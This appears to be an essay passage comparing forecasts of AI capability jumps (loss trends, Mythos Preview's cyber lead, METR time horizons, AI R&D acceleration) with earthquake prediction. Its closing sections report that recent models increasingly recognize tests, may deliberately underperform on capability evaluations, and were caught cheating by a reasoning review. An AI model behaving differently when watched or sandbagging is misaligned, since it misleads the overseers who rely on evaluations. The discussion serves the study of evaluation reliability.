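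When OpenAI published its loss figures in November 2026, Yudkowsky objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Seismologists had a similar problem at Parkfield, where they could measure the strain on the fault but not how much strain it could withstand.

### Forecasts and surprises

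At least one forecast of an AI ability has passed a prospective test. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) describes a prediction, recorded before the model's training ended, of how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems. The researchers based the prediction on models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power, and it came close. They excluded the 15 hardest problems, and GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. The forecast was for a larger version of existing models on a known test, which is an easier case than a new ability or training method.

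Claude Mythos Preview was more of a surprise. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organizations because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, mostly tests of exploiting flaws, and compared the model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. A forecaster who extended the trend would have expected Mythos Preview's level of skill, but not until about November.

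*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, which had tracked AI hacking skills since 2023, describes the model as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, points to sophisticated skills in the models of 2025 and a notable jump with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. These earlier signs were reasons to expect further progress, but neither account cites a forecast of the size or date of the April jump.

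If a developer sets a warning threshold six months of typical progress below a dangerous level, a model that arrives seven months ahead of trend could pass both in a single release. The margin has to be larger than the largest plausible jump, but one jump measured this roughly gives little idea of how large that is.

Loss has a mixed record. GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which was almost three years older, and Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. o3 was one of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and loss alone would not have shown their arrival.

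Loss began to fall much faster in 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, used OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models, all measured on the same sample of the company's own code. In their best fit, loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. Because loss is an average logarithm, the typical probability given to a correct token rose by about 2% a year before the break and 17% a year after.

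Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a METR note of December 5 on why loss broke its trend while ECI and another index, MCI, did not. The METR researchers hypothesized that models differ in how well they use longer outputs. So loss barely moved during one large gain in capability, then dropped sharply without a matching break in these indices.

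At least one forecast based on task length was too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. In February, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours. Doubling every seven months would bring that to about 34 hours by the end of December, and doubling every four months, the rate given in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), would bring it to about 74. The forecaster warned against taking the 12 hours literally, because the tests include few very long tasks and the estimates of how long those take humans are often guesses.

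Ge and colleagues had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from METR's data. In early February 2026 they argued that the trend had already passed its inflection point, after which growth slows. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 that same month, which is also when Cotra and Denain place the break in OpenAI's loss. An S-shaped curve looks much like an exponential one until well past the inflection point, so a short record can support either.

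The pace of AI research also surprised some experts. METR examined internal data at Anthropic, and its main estimate was that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times (reported in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing part of the research. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year. The top of his range equals the bottom of METR's, so his forecast was probably too low.

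*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, came closer. It described AI systems speeding up their own development, and Mowshowitz puts actual progress several months ahead of its timeline. That makes it a fairly good public forecast of an acceleration, although it contains many claims and readers can disagree about which to score.

Ajeya Cotra of METR read METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and Anthropic's safety policy, and concluded that the company had apparently already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Outsiders cannot fully check this conclusion because, according to the assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

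### Applying the earthquake tests

**Was the signal named in advance?** OpenAI published its loss record nine months after the February break, so the match between falling loss and the year's advances is retrospective. The date of the break was also estimated from the data. A two-part line has four adjustable quantities (a starting level, two slopes and the date of the break), which is a lot for 13 models. Epoch AI built its cybersecurity index after Mythos appeared, partly from benchmarks released since then. This is a reasonable way to measure a jump, but it cannot establish that the index would have predicted one.

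Whether a speedup appears also depends on the measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up on other metrics around the time reasoning models arrived, but not on an index built from a test called WeirdML V2. That test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. A researcher who chose a metric after seeing the results could report either a speedup or none.

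Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training methods could come as early as 2027. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027. Pachocki's forecast cannot be proved wrong in 2027, because "as early as" sets no deadline. Todd's is easier to test because it has a date, but someone would first have to define "leading".

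**What baseline does the signal beat?** AI has no agreed equivalent of ETAS, the baseline model for testing earthquake precursors, but critics have proposed ordinary explanations for the recent accelerations. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) proposes, as a null hypothesis for the loss data, that OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power at once. If so, the rapid fall in loss should slow once the backlog runs out, whereas a fall caused by AI-driven research could continue or speed up.

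The blogger nostalgebraist makes a similar argument about Anthropic in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's rate of progress on ECI roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up only once, so Anthropic's speedup may come from the same change in training, made later, rather than from AI-assisted research. METR had access to internal data that nostalgebraist did not, but the redactions prevent outsiders from judging how well that data rules out this explanation.

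Whether Mythos was a jump depends on the baseline. Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos fit the trend after accounting for the elapsed time and the developers' renewed ability to build larger models, but that this renewed ability was effectively a break in trend itself. A forecaster would have had to predict the increase in model size before predicting Mythos's capabilities.

**Did anyone count the periods without a jump?** Suppose an indicator rose before all five of five past jumps. If its true hit rate is h, the chance of such a record is h⁵. Setting this equal to 5% gives

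h = 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.55

Even a perfect record shows, at 95% confidence, only that the hit rate is at least about 55%, so the indicator could still miss nearly half of future jumps.

The five successes also don't show how often the indicator gives false alarms. If researchers checked it every month for five years, 55 months would have no jump. Half of its signals would be correct if it also rose in five of those months, but only 8% would be if it rose in all 55. The same base-rate problem makes a good earthquake precursor a poor alarm. Showing at 95% confidence that false signals occur in fewer than 5% of quiet months would take 59 quiet months in a row without one, or nearly five years. OpenAI's loss record covers only about four years.

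That record contains a possible false alarm. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model released in early 2025, had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, a far more capable model released more than a year later. Anyone who treated low loss as a warning would have expected GPT-5.5's abilities much too soon.

**Did the measuring method change?** At Parkfield, a change in how the USGS calculated magnitudes created a convincing but false lull in earthquakes. The loss data may have a similar problem. OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, with GPT-4o in 2024. If the same text becomes 10% fewer tokens, an equally good model has a loss per token about 11% higher. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, the improvement before 2026 would look slower than it was, and the later acceleration would look too large. But the switch came well before February 2026, so it cannot explain the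 sharp fall since then. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the curve's shape might be a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

METR changed its time horizons more openly. Its November 2026 update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer, so anyone scoring an earlier forecast has to decide which set of tasks to use. The scale is also uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analyzed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. A steadily improving model will therefore seem to leap across that range. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is much harder than going from 3 minutes to 30, though both are tenfold increases.

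The long-run trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the treatment of human completion times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, or five to eight months of progress at a doubling time of four to seven months. A threshold set at a fixed task length could therefore be off by about as much as Mythos Preview's lead over the trend.

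Counts of software flaws have a different weakness, because they depend on how much people search. Serious flaws reported by 21 organizations exceeded their 2025 level by 142% in April 2026 and by 262% in May, just after Mythos Preview's release. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to the search. As with the extra observers in Liaoning before the Haicheng earthquake, more searching produces more findings even if nothing else has changed. Epoch AI therefore considers the gain in finding flaws unclear, although it has good evidence for the gain in exploiting them.

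### How models differ from faults

Developers have some large advantages over seismologists, who cannot load a fault to see whether it is ready to break. A developer can give a model the dangerous task itself in a controlled setting, repeat the test many times before release, and test versions saved during training. Epoch AI reports that an early version of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5 in hacking skill, while the version released to partners in April was much stronger. Anthropic could measure that difference directly, without needing a precursor, but outsiders who had results only for the early version underestimated the final one.

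Developers can also train a series of small models by the same method and check whether the results predict a larger one, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. Seismologists lack a comparable experiment because laboratory faults have proved a poor guide to natural ones. AI developers release several models a year, so a forecasting rule for AI can be tested much more often than one for large earthquakes.

AI developers also control the event they are trying to predict. They can pause training, keep a model from the public or add safeguards, whereas no government can postpone an earthquake. Warnings about AI can therefore be less accurate and still be useful. A false alarm that delays a release by two weeks may be expensive for a company, but it is far easier to accept than evacuating a city. An indicator that is wrong most of the time could still be worth using if each alarm leads only to more testing.

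AI is also harder to monitor because a model may recognize a test and behave differently, whereas a fault does not react to a strainmeter. METR's *Notes* describe a November 2026 study that covered 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap. A model could also deliberately underperform on a capability test. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon includes a section on both problems.

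If a model deliberately failed a test, its low score would not show that it lacks the ability, which would undermine the argument from prerequisites. The problem is worst for tests of situational awareness, since a model that understands its situation well is also better able to recognize the test. If officials then treated the low score as proof of safety, they would repeat the error of L'Aquila, where an official promised that there was no danger because there was no clear warning.

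Evaluators have some ways to check whether a model is strategically underperforming. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning before release, which helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be doing so. The review also caught many cases of cheating. METR expected extending this approach to more capable models to take considerable work. In late 2026, a METR update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also described those capabilities in its title as "getting harder to measure".

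Outsiders also see only part of the record of AI progress. Seismic networks have gaps too, but AI companies can keep their results secret. Mowshowitz shows that with public models alone, one can argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. A general acceleration is much more apparent when the company's unreleased models are included.

Finally, using an indicator can change what it measures. According to Lorica's summary of Kaplan's post, a limit on pretraining would give developers a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, and time to find better training methods. Either would raise capability at a given loss, so the old relationship between loss and capability would no longer hold. Seismologists can test a precursor for decades on faults that barely change, but a five-year test of an AI indicator would probably have to use models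 built by methods that did not exist when the test began.
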